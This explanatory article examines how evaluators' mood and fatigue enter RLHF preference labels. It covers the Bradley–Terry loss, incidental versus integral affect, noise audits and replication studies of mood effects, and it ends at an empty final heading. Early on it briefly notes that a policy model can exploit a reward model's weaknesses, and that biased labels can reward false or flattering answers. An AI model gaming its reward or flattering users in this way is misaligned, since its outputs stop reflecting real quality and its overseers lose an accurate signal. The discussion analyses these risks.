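# Treating Human Evaluator Emotion as Noise or Signal in Preference Learning

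## What does a preference label record, and how does a reward model learn from it?

Preference learning is the part of AI training in which developers show people two answers to the same prompt, ask which is better, and adjust a language model towards the kind of answer people chose. The people who judge the answers, called evaluators, are usually paid workers and sometimes ordinary users of the product. They have moods, get tired and react to what they read. The standard training method uses a short formula that contains an assumption about how much any of that matters.

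In an invented example, a user writes that her father died nine days ago and that she cannot sleep. Reply A is four warm paragraphs long and asks what he was like. Reply B uses three sentences to offer condolences, explain that sleeplessness is common after a death, and suggest seeing a doctor if it continues. The evaluator, who is nine hours into a shift and has read many sad messages since lunch, picks B. The dataset records only that B was preferred to A.

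Perhaps the evaluator was hardly reading by then and could as easily have picked A. Perhaps tired people tend to prefer short answers, so the next evaluator at the end of a shift would also pick B. Or perhaps B really is better for someone exhausted, and an exhausted evaluator was well placed to notice. The label is the same in every case, but a developer who knew the reason for it would want to use it differently in each. Should a model that learns from such labels treat the evaluator's condition as random error, as a bias to remove, or as information?

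### From a choice to a trained model

The usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), starts from a language model that developers have already trained on a great deal of text and then on example answers written by people. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, explain that developers go beyond these examples because politeness, tone and harmlessness rarely have one correct answer to imitate, and because people find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

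So the first step is to collect comparisons. Evaluators see a prompt with two answers and pick one, and each pick becomes a preference label. In the second step developers fit a reward model, which gives any answer to any prompt a single score. It is often a pretrained language model with its final layer swapped for one that produces a number. In the third step the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Liu and colleagues write the goal of this last step as

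$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \tau\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi$ is the language model in training, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a fixed reference copy, usually the model from before this step. The second term measures how far $\pi$ has drifted from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $\tau$ sets how heavily that drift is penalized. Developers add the penalty because the reward model is imperfect, and a language model trained to score well can exploit the reward model's weaknesses instead of giving better answers.

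The evaluator takes part only in the first step. Any effect that nine hours of work had on the choice between A and B reaches the language model only through the reward model's scores.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on the preference pairs. *VRM* (2026), a paper on reward modelling, notes that DPO is mathematically equivalent to RLHF under certain conditions. DPO also normally uses the same formula for how people choose.

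### The formula, and where it puts the evaluator

That formula is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. The chance that an evaluator prefers answer A to answer B is a logistic function of the difference between their scores:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If A and B have equal scores, A has a 50% chance of being preferred. If A's score is 1 higher, the chance is $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or about 73%. If it is 3 higher, the chance is about 95%.

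Nobody observes the scores, so training has to work backwards from the choices. For each comparison, with $y_w$ the answer the evaluator chose and $y_l$ the one the evaluator passed over, the loss is

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

and training adjusts the reward model to make the average loss small. Suppose the reward model currently puts A ahead by 1. A label in favour of A costs 0.31. A label in favour of B costs 1.31, and it also pulls on the gap about 2.7 times as hard. An odd choice at the end of a shift therefore moves the scores more than an expected one does.

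If 73 of 100 evaluators pick A over B, the fitted gap in reward is almost exactly 1. At that gap, the 73 weak pulls toward a larger gap balance the 27 strong pulls toward a smaller one.

The formula treats those 27 choices as chance. The score $r(x,y)$ depends only on the prompt and the answer, not on who was judging, at what hour or in what mood. Equivalently, every evaluator perceives the same true score for each answer plus a random disturbance, drawn afresh each time from a fixed bell-like distribution (the Gumbel), and picks the answer with the higher total. Any effect of mood or fatigue has to be part of that disturbance, which by assumption is unrelated to the content of the answers or to the previous comparison.

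But 73 rested evaluators who would always pick A and 27 tired ones who would always pick B would together produce the same split and the same fitted gap. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) proves, without assuming that comparison data come from hidden scores, that fitting the Bradley–Terry model finds the version of that model closest to the choice frequencies in the data, however those frequencies arose. A reward model fitted to both rested and tired judgements therefore approximates the choice frequencies of the two groups combined.

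Nathan Lambert, who teaches a course on these methods, says in *Lecture 8* that one score compresses helpfulness, honesty, tone, length and taste together with the evaluator's psychology, culture and interface, and that developers then "optimize hard against that number".

### Random error, systematic bias and signal

Random error is variation that has no consistent direction and shrinks when many judgements are averaged. If the tired evaluator's slips favour A as often as B, they make individual labels less reliable, but A still comes out ahead of B over thousands of labels. The slips can still make A's lead look smaller than it is.

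Systematic bias shifts labels in a consistent direction, so averaging doesn't remove it. Suppose reply A deserves a lead of 1 over a shorter reply B, but fatigue gives every short reply a bonus of 0.5. A then wins 62% of comparisons instead of 73%. Ten thousand more labels from the ends of shifts would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong lead.

Signal is variation that carries information about the quantity the reward model should learn, so whether an evaluator's feeling counts as signal depends on what that quantity is. If a weary evaluator leans towards B because of their weariness, that lean might be informative when the aim is to find the reply that a worn-out, bereaved reader would find most useful. It is a bias when the aim is to find the reply that a rested evaluator would endorse on reflection.

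Affect is any feeling of goodness or badness, including moods and emotions. A mood is a mild, lasting feeling that is not about any specific object. Psychologists distinguish integral affect, which is caused by the thing being judged, from incidental affect, which is caused by something else. Fatigue is the gradual loss of willingness or capacity for effort during sustained work. Evaluator state is the broad term for a person's temporary condition while judging, including their attention.

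*Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), which questions whether RLHF data reflect real preferences, gives three conditions under which disagreement between evaluators is mostly random error and pooling many labels recovers the signal. Evaluators must share an understanding of what they are judging, their views must be stable over time and context, and the interface must capture those views without distorting them. The paper accepts that many RLHF tasks plausibly meet these conditions, especially those where one answer is clearly better. It also allows that unstable choices can be usable. An evaluator who picks A in 75% of contexts, for example, has a weak preference for A, and training on it can be defensible.

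The same paper, however, lists emotional support among the matters where people may construct a preference on the spot from whatever is salient at that moment. The choice between A and B is a judgement of that kind, so the formula alone does not justify the random-error reading there.

### Comparisons and ratings

An evaluator can compare two answers and pick the better one, or rate a single answer, say from 1 to 5. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, common practice is to train on comparisons and keep ratings as extra information.

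Many interfaces ask evaluators how strongly they prefer one response to another. On a 5-point scale, the evaluator can mark A as much better, A as better, a tie, B as better, or B as much better. Early work at Anthropic used an 8-point scale with no midpoint, so evaluators could not declare a tie. The developers reduced each answer to a win or loss before training the reward model. As a result, an evaluator who slightly preferred B leaves the same label as one who was certain, or one who had no preference but had to choose and picked B.

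Mood can also affect ratings and comparisons differently. Liu and colleagues point out that comparisons identify only differences between scores, because adding the same amount to every score does not change the likelihood of the data. A good mood that makes both replies look better by the same amount would therefore raise both ratings but leave the comparison unchanged. This is a mathematical result, not a finding about how mood affects people's judgments. If irritation lowers an evaluator's opinion of a four-paragraph reply more than of a three-sentence one, its effect does not cancel out in the comparison.

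The same person can rate the same reply very differently at different times. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for repeated items in PRISM, a dataset of people's scores for answers from many language models. They found that one evaluator had scored the same reply to "Hello", a stock greeting with an offer of help, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. They interpreted this as the evaluator having no real opinion, since there is so little in a greeting to have an opinion about. A change of mood could also produce such a spread, and three scores are not enough to tell which explanation is right. The case is also a striking example they picked out, so it is weak evidence of how often this happens.

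### What the datasets keep

A typical preference record contains little information. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026) uses examples from HelpSteer, a family of human preference datasets from the chip maker NVIDIA. Each example contains a prompt, two candidate answers, a preference label and a reason of one or two sentences in the evaluator's words. Many datasets lack this written reason, which might occasionally reveal irritation or boredom. Some interfaces have also let evaluators add notes or rate the whole conversation.

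Datasets are less consistent in recording who gave a label and when. Ghafouri and colleagues chose PRISM and one other dataset because both let them find similar prompts that the same person had scored. They write that more widely used RLHF datasets lack the repeated items, varied wordings or time data needed for such a check, since the same person rarely judges the same output twice.

The usual record has no field for the evaluator's mood, the hours they had worked, or what they had read just before. If every label has a timestamp and an evaluator identifier, a researcher could reconstruct the order of items and the rough length of a shift, but not the evaluator's mood. The record of the choice between A and B would not include the nine hours of work or the sad messages read since lunch.

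Outsiders can check little of this at the large developers. Lambert reports that, as of 2026, no open model has been released with both fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. Professional workforces produce the data for the most popular models, typically under contracts with specialist vendors that deliver it in weekly batches. Lambert lists how the workplace affects the labels as an open question.

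### Human labels beside AI graders and checkable rewards

Human comparisons are now one source of reward among several. For mathematics and code, a program can often check an answer against a known solution or a test. For open-ended tasks, *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes a recent turn to rubrics, which are lists of explicit criteria. An AI judge applies the criteria and combines the results into one score. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) cites technical reports from DeepSeek and Xiaomi as signs that rubrics, AI-written judgements and programmed checks matter in large-scale training. Lambert says that teams new to RLHF often leave out human data because it is costly and awkward to collect.

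The largest developers still use human preference data. In the September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic states that workers on data platforms help to improve its models through "preference selection". Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) lists human-preference data among the material used in the later training of the Gemini 3 Pro family. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 mentions preference data used during reinforcement learning, without separating human from AI judgements, and adds that the company may train on chats where users pressed a feedback button such as a thumbs up or down. A developer knows even less about the state of mind of a user who presses such a button than about that of a worker on a shift.

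These documents establish that human preferences are still used, but not how much they contribute. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) states that most providers depend heavily on RLHF but disclose little about the process. Lambert is more guarded and says the exact balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open the possibility of a declining role for human feedback, but judge that preference data remain central to safety training, personalization and evaluation.

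Human labels also affect training indirectly, through AI judges. The HelpSteer examples above trained an AI judge, with the human label as the correct answer. A judge trained on tired evaluators' labels could pass on their leanings to every model it grades.

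## When does an evaluator's feeling say something about the answer being judged?

The evaluator who picked the short condolence reply had been reading sad messages since lunch. Some of what that person felt was a reaction to the two replies on the screen, and some carried over from the hours before. People are not good at telling the two apart.

### Feelings about the answer and feelings about something else

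*The Arithmetic of Emotion* (Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues, 2016) describes someone eating ice cream in a sunny park when a charity worker shows them a photograph of Rokia, a seven-year-old facing starvation. The distress at the photograph is integral affect, and the good mood from the sun and ice cream is incidental. Both will probably influence the donation.

The usual explanation of how the sunshine affects the decision is feelings-as-information theory, which the psychologists Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore began to develop in the early 1980s. According to this theory, people use their feelings as evidence. When they evaluate something, they implicitly ask themselves "How do I feel about this?" (Schwarz and Clore, *Mood as Information*, 2003) and answer from whatever they happen to be feeling. Schwarz writes in *Feelings-as-Information Theory* (2010) that people are more sensitive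 to their feelings than to the source of those feelings. By default, they assume a feeling is about whatever has their attention.

People who judge answers all day are probably more likely to mistake a mood than an emotion for a reaction to the answer, because an emotion usually has an obvious object, such as whatever made them angry. Schwarz and Clore suggest that anger may affect unrelated judgements most after it has faded into irritability and is no longer linked to its original cause.

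People who notice where a feeling came from tend to discount it, and can discount it too much. Schwarz describes an interviewer in a miserable mood who blames the mood for all of their dislike of a candidate and so rates the candidate too highly. An evaluator who knows they are in a bad mood might therefore produce a label biased in the answer's favor.

Schwarz also reports that people rely on their feelings more when they are short of time or attention, and less when they know the subject well or are deciding for someone else. Evaluators often work quickly, which should make them rely on their feelings more, but they are supposed to judge on behalf of users, which should make them do so less. The theory gives no way to tell which effect is stronger.

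### One annoyed evaluator, three causes

Suppose a user asks whether 0.999…, with the nines repeating forever, equals 1. It does, because a third is 0.333…, and tripling it gives both 0.999… and 1. An evaluator compares two answers, gets annoyed while reading answer A, and picks answer B.

In one version of the story, both answers are correct, but answer A opens by remarking that anyone who paid attention at school would know this. The evaluator's annoyance is integral, meaning that the answer itself caused it, and the user would quite likely have felt it too. If the reward model is supposed to score tone, this label is accurate training data.

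In another version, A is polite and explains the point better than B. The evaluator is irritable because her train never came that morning, though she has stopped thinking about it. Her irritation is incidental. It makes A lose only if it lowers her opinion of A more than her opinion of B, perhaps because A is longer or because A was on the screen when she noticed how irritated she felt.

In the last version, A is polite and correct, and B claims that 0.999… is slightly less than 1. The evaluator has believed B's claim since school, and A annoys her because it contradicts her. Her annoyance is integral by any definition, since she would not feel it if she had not read A. But it is useless as a guide to which answer is right, and her label trains the reward model to prefer a false answer. When an evaluator likes an answer because it flatters them, that feeling is also integral and also useless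 as a guide to which answer is right.

The distinction between integral and incidental affect is about where a feeling came from, not whether it is a good guide to quality. According to Schwarz, an integral feeling gives valid information about the person's *response* to the thing being judged. How much that response reveals about the thing itself depends on what provoked it.

*Emotion and Decision Making* (Lerner, Li and colleagues, 2014), a review of 35 years of research, describes how emotion can both help and mislead people making decisions. Some people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a brain area that helps to combine emotion with thought, keep choosing a risky financial option over a safer one, to the point of bankruptcy, even though they understand that it is the worse choice. They seem to lack the fear that would steer other people away. But a feeling about the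 option being judged can also mislead. Someone who is afraid of flying may decide to drive, although driving the same distance is far more likely to kill them.

*Emotion and Rationality*, another review, lists some regular errors in using integral feelings to measure value. These feelings favour immediate rewards over delayed ones, and they respond more to whether something is present than to how much of it there is. In one experiment, people offered much more money to save four pandas than to save one when researchers represented the number abstractly, but the offers did not differ when the presentation was emotionally rich. If evaluators behave like those donors, one alarming sentence in an answer might bother them about as much as four would. That is a guess, and researchers would have to test it on preference labels.

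The evidence in these reviews does not cover evaluators who are annoyed by both the train and the condescension, though such cases must be common. Västfjäll and colleagues note that researchers have mostly studied integral and incidental affect separately, so little is known about how the two combine.

### When everyone has the same feeling

A second opinion would correct the false belief about 0.999… if the second evaluator knew the mathematics. But if most evaluators share the belief, most of them will share the annoyance too, and their agreement will look like confirmation.

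Sunstein (2024), in *The outrage heuristic*, reviews experiments in which mock jurors read about personal injury cases and rated how outrageous the defendant's conduct was and how severely the defendant deserved punishment. Their ratings were so consistent that the judgement of one group of six predicted the judgement of another. Yet when the researchers varied the chance that such wrongdoing would be detected, the punishments did not change. Under the economic theory of deterrence they should have, because it takes a larger penalty to deter an offence that people usually get away with. Adding more jurors would have measured the public's outrage more precisely, but the punishments would still not have reflected the chance of detection.

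Whether that is an error depends on the purpose of punishment. Sunstein calls the resulting mistakes serious and systematic "from the utilitarian point of view", but someone who thinks punishment should match how bad the conduct was would say the jurors were doing their job.

The same experiments also show that people can share a feeling but report it differently. Groups that agreed in rating the conduct's outrageousness at four out of six might award \$500,000 or \$10 million, because people had no shared sense of how many dollars a given amount of outrage was worth. Evaluators who score answers on an open-ended scale could have the same problem, which is one reason to ask for comparisons instead.

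### Level, pattern and occasion noise

In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein start with the scatter in people's judgements and ask what it consists of. They define noise as unwanted variability in judgements of the same case. In an interview with Nesterak, *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About 'Noise'*, Kahneman gives the equation behind the book: mean squared error equals bias squared plus noise squared, where bias is the average error and noise is the variability of the errors.

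When many evaluators score the same answers out of 100, some are more generous than others across the board, which is level noise. Some also have lasting personal reactions to particular kinds of answer, such as always marking down jokes, which is stable pattern noise. And one person may give the same answer different scores on different days, which is occasion noise. In an interview with McKinsey Quarterly, Sibony gives the example of a manager who is in a better mood than on other days when reviewing someone's performance. *Precision in the Face of Noise*, which applies the book's ideas to cancer radiotherapy, names fatigue and time pressure as sources of occasion noise.

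If the three kinds are independent, their variances add up. Take standard deviations of 6 points for level noise, 8 for stable pattern noise and 5 for occasion noise:

$$6^2 + 8^2 + 5^2 = 36 + 64 + 25 = 125$$

Occasion noise is 25/125, or 20% of the total variance. The standard deviation of all the noise is $\sqrt{125}$, about 11.2 points. If a developer could remove every effect of mood, fatigue and distraction, the standard deviation would fall to 10. These figures are invented, but the book's tentative view is that occasion noise is usually a small share of the total.

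The shares change when evaluators compare answers instead of scoring them. A generous evaluator is generous to both answers, so level noise drops out. That leaves 64 + 25 = 89, of which occasion noise is 28%. This assumes occasion noise affects each answer separately, not both alike.

Occasion noise is harder to measure than to define. Suppose a jokey answer averages 60 across all evaluators, and one evaluator generally scores 4 points above the others. We would expect her to give it about 64, but she gives it 52. The 12-point gap might come from a lasting dislike of jokes or from a bad mood that day, and single scores from another hundred people would not show which. Her scores for other jokey answers would offer a hint, but to isolate the effect of the occasion, she has to score the same answer again.

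When she does, the answer, her general generosity and her dislike of jokes are all unchanged, so subtracting one score from the other cancels their effects. This leaves the difference between two independent draws of occasion noise, which has a variance of 25 + 25 = 50. A researcher who collects many such repeats can therefore recover the 25 by halving the variance of the differences.

The method will underestimate occasion noise if the evaluator remembers her first score and repeats it, and overestimate it if she has genuinely changed her mind in the meantime. If both sittings come at the end of a long shift, fatigue will affect both scores in the same way, so its effect will look like a stable trait.

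*Accuracy and reliability of forensic handwriting comparisons* used this design with 65 handwriting examiners, who judged some sets of samples twice, typically with about 70 other sets in between. Across 620 pairs of conclusions, the examiners repeated their first conclusion 68% of the time and came within one category of it 92% of the time. The two conclusions were flatly opposed in 1% of the pairs. The study measured how often conclusions changed, but the changes could reflect fatigue, mood or wavering over a hard case.

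When nobody repeats a judgement, the two kinds of pattern noise, stable pattern noise and occasion noise, can't be separated. *Why do reviewers disagree?*, an analysis of 134,000 reviews for four research funders, found that disagreement came mostly from how particular reviewers responded to particular applications, and much less from some reviewers being harsher in general. It groups both kinds of pattern noise together as part of this interaction between reviewer and application. *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning* likewise measured level and pattern noise in the labels of two AI tests. Ordinary preference datasets rarely contain repeated judgements, so the two kinds usually can't be separated there either.

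Occasion noise can be systematic, although its name suggests random error. *Judges matter more than papers in post-publication research assessment* (2026) repeats a warning from the book that variability that looks like noise at one level of analysis may be systematic at another. For example, an evaluator's scores might look randomly scattered when pooled across a week, but sorting them by hour would show a bias if they were lower every evening.

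### Four roles that a state can play

An evaluator's state can therefore enter a preference label in at least four ways. The examples below are invented.

| Role of the state | Example | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Random error | A tired evaluator loses track of which answer was on the left and clicks the wrong one. | The evaluator changes some choices when shown the same pairs again, with no consistent direction. |
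| Systematic bias | Late in a shift, evaluators pick the shorter answer because it is less work to read. | With pairs assigned at random, choices move towards short answers as the hours pass, and the same evaluators reverse them when rested. |
| Information about the answer | A sneering sentence irritates the evaluator. | Evaluators in different moods dislike the same answer, and the irritation goes away when someone deletes the sentence. |
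| Information about what a person in that state needs | An exhausted evaluator cannot take in four paragraphs of condolence and finds three sentences a relief. | Exhausted readers are better served by the short reply, by their own later account or by some other measure, and rested readers are not. |

One state can play several of these roles at once. Fatigue might cause some misclicks and also a preference for short answers, which might reflect partly laziness and partly insight into what tired people can absorb.

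Random error is relatively easy to distinguish from a consistent lean, at least in principle, because the difference shows up in the labels once somebody records the hour and repeats some of the pairs. It is much harder to distinguish an unwanted lean towards short answers from information about what exhausted readers need, because both produce exactly the same labels, with more wins for short answers late in the shift. Settling the question requires evidence from the readers. Even if evaluators change their minds the next morning, that isn't enough, because a rested person may have forgotten what it was like to be exhausted.

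The evaluator's state also differs from the user's. An evaluator exhausted by nine hours of labelling may not have the same needs as a user exhausted by nine days of grief.

### What the reward model is meant to estimate

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, offer notation that makes the problem easier to see. They let the Bradley–Terry score $r(x,y)$ depend on the evaluator's state $s$ as well, so that the chance of preferring A to B becomes

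$$p_s(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A \mid s) - r(x,B \mid s)\big)$$

The dataset mixes these probabilities, weighted by how often each state occurred during labelling. The paper proposes a hypothesis and a way to test it, but reports no measurements of evaluators' states. The researchers expect the effects of state to average out if those effects are independent and centred on one stable preference, but not necessarily otherwise.

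In the earlier example of the bereaved user, suppose the long reply A leads the short reply B by 1 when evaluators are rested and trails by 1 when they are exhausted. Rested evaluators then pick A 73% of the time and exhausted ones 27% of the time. With equal numbers of labels from each group, A wins half the comparisons, and the fitted reward model scores the two replies equally.

Whether that result is wrong depends on what the reward model is meant to estimate. If the target is what a rested person would choose, A should be ahead by 1, and the exhausted evaluators' labels have biased the estimate. If the target is what an exhausted person would choose, A should be *behind* by 1, and the bias comes from the rested evaluators' labels. If the target is the overall split among evaluators as they actually come to work, a tie is correct and there is no bias to remove. The labels, the evaluators'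 states and the arithmetic are the same in all three cases. Choosing a target means deciding what the system is for, and collecting more labels can't settle that.

The same thing happens with lasting differences between people. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) sets out two statistical models of labelling. One assumes a single true label $\mu_j$ for each item $j$. The other gives each evaluator $i$ their own true label, $\mu_{ij} = \mu_j + \delta_{ij}$, where $\delta_{ij}$ is that person's stable way of reading the item. If one evaluator always finds "You're being ridiculous" offensive and another never does, only the first model requires treating one of them as mistaken. Both models still leave fatigue and distraction in the error term. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk go further by making the score itself depend on a passing state.

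The wording of the task also matters because it affects what evaluators use their feelings to judge. Leonard Martin and colleagues found that happy people rated a sad story less favourably than sad people did. Martin concluded that a good mood can signal that a story is bad. Schwarz and Clore argue instead that the happy feeling still signalled an enjoyable story, but participants were judging whether it succeeded as a sad story, and being enjoyable counted against it.

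The same feeling can count for or against an answer, and its relevance depends on the evaluator's task. Warmth felt on reading a condolence reply is relevant if the task is to pick the more comforting reply, but mostly irrelevant if it is to pick the one with sounder advice about sleep. An evaluator told only to pick the better response must also choose the criterion, and may choose a different one in the evening than in the morning.

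## How much do mood and fatigue change people's judgements?

For more than forty years, psychologists have studied how mood and fatigue affect judgement, mostly by asking people how satisfied they are with their lives, how much a gamble is worth to them, or how soon a caller needs to see a doctor. Early experiments found large effects, but later, larger and stricter studies have mostly found small effects or none.

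Many of these studies report their results as Cohen's $d$, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. If we pick one person at random from a cheerful group and one from a gloomy group, the cheerful person gives the higher rating half the time when mood makes no difference, about 56% of the time when $d$ is 0.2, and about 71% of the time when $d$ is 0.8.

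### Life satisfaction in a strange room and on a rainy day

*Mood, misattribution, and judgments of well-being* (Schwarz and Clore, 1983) reported the experiments behind feelings-as-information theory. They tested two explanations for why people in a bad mood judge their lives more harshly. A bad mood might call up bad memories, which then lower the judgement. Or people might treat the feeling itself as evidence, in which case they should stop using it once they believe it has an unrelated cause.

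Schwarz and Clore recall that they ran the experiment in a small, dark, soundproofed room and told students that the study was about memory for sounds. They warned some students that the room had made earlier visitors tense and depressed, told others that it had made visitors elated, and told the rest nothing about the room. The students listened to some piano notes and then described a happy or sad event from their own lives, supposedly to fill a 25-minute wait. Finally, they rated their lives as a whole.

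Among the 61 students, those who had described a sad event reported being less satisfied with their lives, unless they could blame the room for how they felt. They had all just spent a long time on a sad memory, so if the memories themselves had lowered their satisfaction, being able to blame the room should not have made a difference.

In the second experiment, interviewers phoned 84 people on sunny or rainy days, pretending to call from out of town. They casually asked some people about the weather first, told others that the study was about weather and mood, and didn't mention the weather to the rest. People were more satisfied with their lives on sunny days, but only if the interviewer hadn't mentioned the weather. The interviewers expected sunshine to make people happier, so they might have influenced that result, but none of them guessed what effect mentioning the weather would have.

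In both experiments, pointing out a cause of people's mood removed the effect of a bad mood on their judgements, but not the effect of a good one. If evaluators behave the same way, reminding them that their shift has been unpleasant might reduce the effect of a bad mood on their labels, but reminding cheerful evaluators that the weather is good would not change theirs.

Simonsohn (2015), in *Rain & Happiness*, puts the weather effect at 1.7 points on a ten-point scale, or about one standard deviation. That is larger than the gap in life satisfaction between people who married in the past year and people who were widowed, which is about 1.5 points on the same scale.

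### What happened when others looked again

Yap and colleagues ran nine replications, published in 2017 as *The Effect of Mood on Judgments of Subjective Well-Being*. Most of them found no reliable effect of mood on life satisfaction.

Simonsohn looked at two much larger sets of data on weather and survey answers. One matched about 90,000 answers from an Australian household survey to weather records, and Simonsohn describes the effect of weather there as basically zero. The other covered a million people in the United States, and the researchers who analyzed it found no effect.

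However, the Australian researchers' own paper, *Subjective wellbeing* (Feddersen, Metcalfe and Wooden, 2016), reports robust evidence that daily weather affects life satisfaction. Both descriptions can be right, because with 90,000 answers, a gap of only about 0.02 points between sunny and rainy days could be statistically significant, even before accounting for the same people answering in several years. The 1983 gap was more than eighty times as large. A post on the blog Overcoming Bias, apparently about the same research, adds that people were slightly more satisfied with life on sunnier days, but no more satisfied with their job, health or neighbourhood.

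Defenders of the original study can point out that the 1983 interviewers chose the first sunny days of spring, when students came outside to play frisbee for the first time in months, while the surveys used ordinary days. Simonsohn replies that the 1983 effect came from the rainy days, which were not unusual because they fell well into a spell of rain. The American researchers also checked days that were unusually sunny or cloudy for the season and found no larger effect. Survey respondents may have already attached their mood to earlier questions, but the Illinois students had also been judging things all day before they were called.

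A better objection is that the weather may hardly change people's moods. Yarkoni (2015), in *the mysterious inefficacy of weather*, notes that studies have largely failed to find such an effect. If rain doesn't put people in a bad mood, we can't learn much about the effects of bad moods from survey data on rain. Simonsohn accepts that the theory could be right even though the weather finding does not hold up. But if weather barely affects mood, the original result is harder to explain, since a tiny change in mood would have had to cause an enormous change in life satisfaction.

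One explanation is sample size. The phone experiment had about 14 people for each combination of weather and wording. A difference between two groups of 14 needs a $d$ of nearly 0.8 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. If the true effect were 0.15, only about one such experiment in twenty would find a significant effect in the right direction, and it would overstate the effect at least fivefold. If journals prefer positive results, readers will see that experiment and few of the others. Reliably detecting an effect of 0.15 takes about 700 people per group.

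Such shrinkage is common in psychology. When researchers repeated 28 published findings with very large samples, the median effect fell from 0.60 to 0.15. This doesn't prove that the 1983 results were a fluke. Schwarz and Clore remember both experiments working on the first attempt, and they wonder whether they have forgotten the complications or were "just plain lucky".

### Can sway, or usually does?

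Even a sound experiment of this kind shows only that mood *can* sway a judgement. The blog Replication Index objects that the experimenters set up conditions in which people were likely to use their mood, so the results don't show how people answer an ordinary survey. The same objection applies to preference labelling. Spending 25 minutes writing about a bereavement may change how an evaluator judges, but few evaluators do this just before they start work.

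Evidence from ordinary conditions is mixed. *Affect and satisfaction time dependency* (2024) repeatedly asked people how they felt and how satisfied they were, and found that the two rose and fell together, which fits the idea that people consult their feelings when they judge their satisfaction. But a good day at work could raise both mood and satisfaction without one causing the other, and the researchers say they can't establish the mechanism.

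*Reevaluating the Strengths and Weaknesses of Self-Report Measures of Subjective Well-Being* (Lucas, 2018) describes a study that asked people about their life satisfaction at the beginning and end of a one-hour interview. The two answers correlated at only 0.62. The questions in between had no major effect on the final answer, and both answers correlated about equally well with the same people's answers from earlier years. People's answers therefore shifted quite a lot within an hour without an obvious cause, which looks more like random error than bias, although the study did not track mood.

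Judging one's life is similar to choosing between two condolence messages in that neither task has an agreed standard and people may work out their answer on the spot. But people rate life satisfaction on its own, so the effect of mood can't cancel out as it may when they compare two messages. An evaluator also has two texts to read, which provide more information than the question "How satisfied are you with your life?"

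### Fear, anger and gambles

An earlier meta-analysis of many experiments found that specific emotions had moderate to large effects on judgements and decisions. Fear and anger are both unpleasant, but they can affect judgements differently. Frightened people tend to feel uncertain and powerless, while angry people tend to feel sure of what happened and who is to blame. Anger might therefore make a gamble look safer, and fear might make it look more dangerous.

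*The influence of incidental emotions on decision-making under risk and uncertainty* (2022) pooled 28 experiments and found different effects for different emotions, partly in line with this theory. The effects also varied between studies, many of which were small. Pooling small studies makes an estimate more precise, but if studies that found nothing went unpublished, the pooled estimate will still be too high.

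Masters, Lloyd and Starmer (2025), in *Do emotional carryover effects carry over?*, randomly assigned 186 students to watch one of three videos: a documentary about the Great Barrier Reef, a frightening scene from *The Shining*, or old news reports about "mad cow disease". The students wrote briefly about what they had seen, then valued two lottery tickets by choosing between each ticket and a series of guaranteed sums. One ticket had a 50% chance of winning £12, and the other had an unknown chance of winning £12.

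*The Shining* raised people's fear by 2.2 points on a scale from 0 to 8, but it lowered the value they put on the 50% ticket by only 16p, which could easily be chance. The news reports had a larger effect. They lowered the value of the ticket with known odds by 48p, which was not quite statistically significant, and the value of the ticket with unknown odds by 59p, which was significant.

The news reports mainly affected men's valuations. Men who watched them valued the 50% ticket 91p lower than men who watched the reef, and the other ticket £1.18 lower. Women's valuations were about 10p lower.

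A drop of £1 is large for a ticket worth £6 on average. But the study had only 86 men, or roughly 29 per video. Splitting the data by sex also makes a striking result more likely to arise by chance, although earlier studies had given the researchers a reason to look. Surprisingly, how frightened the men felt after *The Shining* did not predict how they valued the tickets, though those who had lost the most calm did value them less. Masters and colleagues treat this part of the analysis as exploratory because their sample was small.

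*Incidental emotions and financial risk-taking* (2026) reports a much larger experiment, with 7,000 people on Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. The researchers published a detailed analysis plan in advance. They showed participants film clips chosen to make them calm, happy, frightened, sad, or a mixture of sad, angry and disgusted, then gave them a choice about risk with real money at stake. A control group made the choice without watching anything.

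The clips had large effects on the emotions they targeted, but there was no evidence that they changed how much risk people took. People made similar choices after positive and negative clips, and neither group differed reliably from people who saw no clip. If the groups were roughly equal in size, each had about a thousand people, enough to detect an effect of around 0.13 most of the time. If people in general were affected as strongly as the men in Masters and colleagues' experiment, the effect should have been obvious.

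A supporter of feelings-as-information theory could reply that people who have just watched a frightening film know why they are frightened, so they discount the feeling more easily than they would a vague bad mood. This defence is reasonable, but many of the experiments that did find an effect also used film clips, and the defence makes their results harder to explain.

Choosing between gambles resembles preference labelling in one way that rating life satisfaction does not, because each row of Masters and colleagues' list is a choice between two options. But the gambles are described in numbers, such as a ticket that pays £12 half the time, whereas evaluators aren't told how much warmth a condolence reply should have. Evaluators may therefore have more room to rely on their feelings than gamblers do, so the 2026 result is weaker evidence about them.

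### Judges before lunch

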